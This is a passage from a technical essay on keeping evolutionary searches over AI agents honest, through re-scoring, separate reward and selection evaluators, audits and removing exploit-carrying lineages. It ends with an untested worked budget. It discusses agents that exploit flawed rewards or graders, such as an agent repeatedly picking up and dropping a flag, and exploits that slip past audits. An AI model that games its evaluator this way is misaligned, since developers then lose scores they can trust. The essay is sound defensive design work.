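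Re-scoring isn't always worthwhile, though. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied a simple algorithm that keeps one string of n bits and changes one bit at a time. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. With probability q, the evaluator sees a copy of the string with one random bit flipped. If the algorithm never scores the current string again, the expected number of rounds to find and correctly score the perfect string is at most

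**(1 + q) × n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))**

With q = 0.5, this is about 6n² rounds, compared with n² in the same formula without noise. If the algorithm instead rescores the current string every round, a noise rate above the order of (log n)/n² makes the search impractically long for large n.

Every new scoring is another chance to underrate a good string. Suppose n is 100, the current string starts with 90 ones, and q is 1 percent. By a rough calculation, the evaluator has almost an even chance of underrating the string before the next real improvement appears. A much worse string can then replace it. A system that keeps the first score avoids this risk. It may keep an inflated score for a while, but one more changed bit is enough to raise the true score to match.

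This result doesn't carry over directly to agents that language models improve. A lucky agent can score 12 points above its true quality, and few single edits improve an agent that much. Antipov and Doerr also studied re-scoring in which each new score replaces the old one, whereas the archive methods combine all the scores, so one bad result can't remove a well-tested agent. How the scores are combined can matter too. *When resampling to cope with noise use median not mean* (2019) proves that, for some kinds of noise, the median of repeated scores allows an efficient search when the average does not.

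Even a well-designed system of re-scoring leaves inherited errors in place, including exploits and, unless the tasks change, luck in the choice of tasks.

### Separate evaluators for reward and selection

A developer can train agents on a reward but select them by a different measure, so that a flaw in the reward doesn't also determine which agents have descendants. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this with 30 neural networks that played Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags.

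Winning is the real goal, but a win or a loss after five minutes gives an agent little information about which of its thousands of actions helped. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of game event, such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent's weights on these rewards, while selection used its estimated chance of winning, calculated from Elo ratings. An agent that did badly enough against a randomly drawn rival copied the rival's weights, hyperparameters and reward table. The system then changed some of the copied values by 20 percent and let the agent play 1,000 games before changing them again.

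Suppose one agent's reward table puts too high a value on picking up a flag, and the agent learns to pick it up and drop it repeatedly. Its reward rises, but it wins fewer games, so other agents' weights and reward tables eventually replace its own. Changing the table matters because selection alone can't stop a fixed reward from teaching every agent the bad habit.

The trained agents beat strong human players, while agents trained by self-play on the game's standard points stopped improving at a lower level. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate evaluators, because the stronger agents also trained in a population and had a different kind of memory.

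Selection by wins can also miss weaknesses, because it tests an agent only against the opponents it meets. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in their agents. On one fixed map that the agents had never seen, the testers were winning consistently after six hours of practice. They had learned the agents' preferred routes and avoided them. On maps that changed with every game, they won only 25 percent of the time. Predictable routes had evidently done the agents little harm in games against each other, so there was little selection against them.

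Using the final result also makes selection slower, because each game gives only a win, a loss or a draw. The separation helps only if the two evaluators have different flaws.

Systems with fixed model weights have no reward to separate, but they can use different tasks for feedback and selection. Hu and Tang did this by taking examples of failures from a separate pool of questions.

### Audits and how they wear out

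An audit, such as the 64-question check that Hu and Tang tested, measures agents on tasks that never influence selection. It can reveal that an agent's progress came from luck or is limited to the selection set, but it doesn't by itself stop a wrong score from spreading. If the audit uses the same grader as selection, it will repeat that grader's mistakes even on new questions.

The training environment of *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a system that evolves machine-learning programs, keeps the correct answers in a private folder that the agents can't see. This stops a program from copying the answers, but the score calculated from them still guides the search, so it can't serve as an independent audit.

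A developer who responds to a bad audit result by discarding the run and starting again is selecting for exploits that the audit misses. Suppose 20 of 100 runs would end with an honest agent and 80 with an exploit, and the audit catches nine out of ten exploits. It passes the 20 honest agents and 8 of the exploits, so a developer who restarts until a run passes will end up with an exploit 29 percent of the time. Repeating the same audit won't reveal the exploit.

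The same happens within a run if the developer returns to an earlier version whenever the audit score falls. The audit is then part of the acceptance rule, and its score becomes less reliable with repeated use, as with any other small selection set. One solution is to divide the reserved questions into several sets and use each for only one decision. This requires many more questions, but used sets can be added to the selection tasks. The last set has to stay unused until the search is over.

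### Removing a whole lineage

When a developer finds an exploit and deletes the agent that has it, the agent's descendants remain in the population. A record of ancestry lets the developer find them. Vesper stores each program as a branch in the version-control system Git and records the program's ancestry in the database. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied shows the family tree of programs within an experiment. The mathematicians who used it also wanted a similar tree of their modified experiments and an easier way to restore earlier versions.

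With such a record, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Test the agent's ancestors, starting with the most recent, to find where the exploit first appeared.
2. List all descendants of that first agent, on every island.
3. Repair the evaluator and score the descendants again. Some may have lost the exploit or contain real improvements.
4. Remove those that still have the exploit, and restore good agents that they displaced.
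5. Score the rest of the stored agents with the repaired evaluator, since the old scores are no longer comparable.

Skipping the third step and deleting every descendant takes less computing but throws away any honest work. The system can restore displaced agents only if it has kept them. Programs and written skills take little storage, but saved neural networks take much more. Saving 40 networks of 2 gigabytes each 100 times during training fills 8 terabytes.

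The system should also record which programs it showed the model as examples, so that it can trace exploits that spread through the prompt. But a model shown five programs may have used none of them, so treating every example as an ancestor soon makes almost the whole population suspect. Shang and colleagues' removal of related skills had this problem. Ancestry also doesn't help when the flaw is in a shared reward, because that flaw can produce the same exploit in unrelated agents.

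### A worked design

The following plan is illustrative and untested. A developer wants to evolve an agent's instructions and code while keeping its model fixed. The budget is 1,000 evaluations, in each of which one agent attempts 64 tasks. The run lasts 20 rounds and uses five islands, each storing five agents. Each island creates six new agents per round and exchanges agents with its neighbours after rounds 5, 10 and 15.

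| Use | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Scoring 600 new agents on the selection set | 600 |
| Re-scoring stored agents, two per island in each round | 200 |
| Second check of about 100 agents before they become parents | 100 |
| Running these parents on 16 separate tasks, to show the model their failures | 25 |
| Auditing each island's best agent before each migration | 15 |
| Final audit of the first and last agents on 256 tasks | 8 |
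| Reserve for removing a lineage | 52 |

The second check covers only agents about to become parents, which takes far less compute than checking all 600. Each audit before a migration uses 64 new tasks, because its result determines whether the island may send agents to its neighbours. It also uses a different grader from the selection set. No decision depends on the final audit.

Suppose an agent scores 12 points too high by luck in round 2 and leads its island. The system scores it again in rounds 3, 4 and 5. Its mean score is then only 3 points too high on average, so a better agent has a fair chance to replace it before the first migration.

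Suppose that six of the 600 new agents contain an exploit, and that all six appear early enough to face an audit. If the second check catches each with 90 percent probability, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one gets through. If the audit independently catches 80 percent of the exploits that remain, the chance that any passes both falls to 11 percent. If the audit tends to miss the same exploits as the check and catches only 20 percent of those that remain, the chance is 39 percent. The developer should therefore make the audit as different from the check as possible, for example by having people grade it.

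An exploit that appears on one island in round 6 can have at most 24 descendants by the audit in round 10, because the island creates only six agents per round. Without islands, it could have up to 120. Scoring the 24 descendants and all 25 stored agents with a repaired evaluator takes at most 49 evaluations, and the reserve is large enough to do this once.

The safeguards use 40 percent of the budget, leaving enough to create 30 new agents per round instead of 50. If the scores were exact, the best of 30 agents would on average exceed the mean by about 9 percent less than the best of 50, so real progress would be slower by roughly that much, and islands would slow it further. The plan also needs 528 tasks, which may be harder to find than the computing power.

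An audit would still miss small exploits. If agents succeed about half the time, an audit score on 64 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it can reveal an exploit worth 20 points but not one worth 3.

How the developer should divide the budget depends on the evaluator. If an exact program always gives the same agent the same score, the 200 re-scorings add no information, and the developer can use that part of the budget for new agents or a more thorough second check. If a language model does the scoring and its results vary widely, 200 re-scorings may be too few.
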